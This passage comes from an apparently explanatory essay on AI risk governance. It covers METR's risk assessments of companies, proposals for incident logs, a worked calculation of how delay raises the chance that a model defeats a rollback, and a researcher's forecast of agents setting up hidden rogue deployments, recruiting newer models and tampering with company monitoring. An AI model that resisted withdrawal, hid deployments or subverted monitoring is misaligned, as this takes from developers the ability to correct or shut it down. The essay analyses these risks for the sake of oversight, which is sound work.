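Outside evaluators only partly correct this. METR let each company in its risk assessment drop out silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor central to its findings. These were concessions to companies that did not have to take part. The companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement on some other arrangements. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before publication.

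METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. The logs would be more useful if they also recorded each time staff proposed withdrawing a model and managers refused. Researchers could then begin to measure how often these refusals coincide with the incidents.

### How delay links the two failures

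Reluctance can also lead directly to resistance, because delay leaves a more capable model to correct. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of defeating a rollback today and that chance doubles every six months. A delay of four and a half months, the time between the first 737 MAX crash and the grounding of the aircraft, would raise it to 3.4 percent. A one-year delay would raise it to 8 percent, and a two-year delay to 32 percent.

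If 30 percent of companies wait a year and the rest act at once, the overall chance that a model defeats the rollback is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.038.

In 63 percent of those failures, the company had hesitated first. The human and model failures are linked even though they have no common cause and the companies that hesitated had models no more inclined to resist than other companies' models.

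A model's power to resist withdrawal grows when its developer gives it new tools, wider access or further training, or uses it to build its successor. Staying on sale does not usually make a model more capable by itself. Delay is therefore most dangerous when the developer keeps developing the model while deciding what to do. A developer that stopped all this work while it investigated would avoid much of the extra risk, and might use the time to improve its monitoring. It would still have to deal with customers who came to depend on the model in the meantime.

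Around the end of August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months. METR's assessment of agents in February and March had found that they could not yet make such a deployment highly robust. Cotra's prediction is one researcher's forecast, but she had seen more of the evidence than most people outside OpenAI.

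She also described how such a deployment could spread. Agents might recruit newer models into the group, try to make them serve the group's interests, and tamper with the company's security and monitoring. Replacing the current model with an earlier version would then not be enough. The company would also have to verify that its computers had not been compromised and that the earlier version still matched its records, and it might need AI to help.
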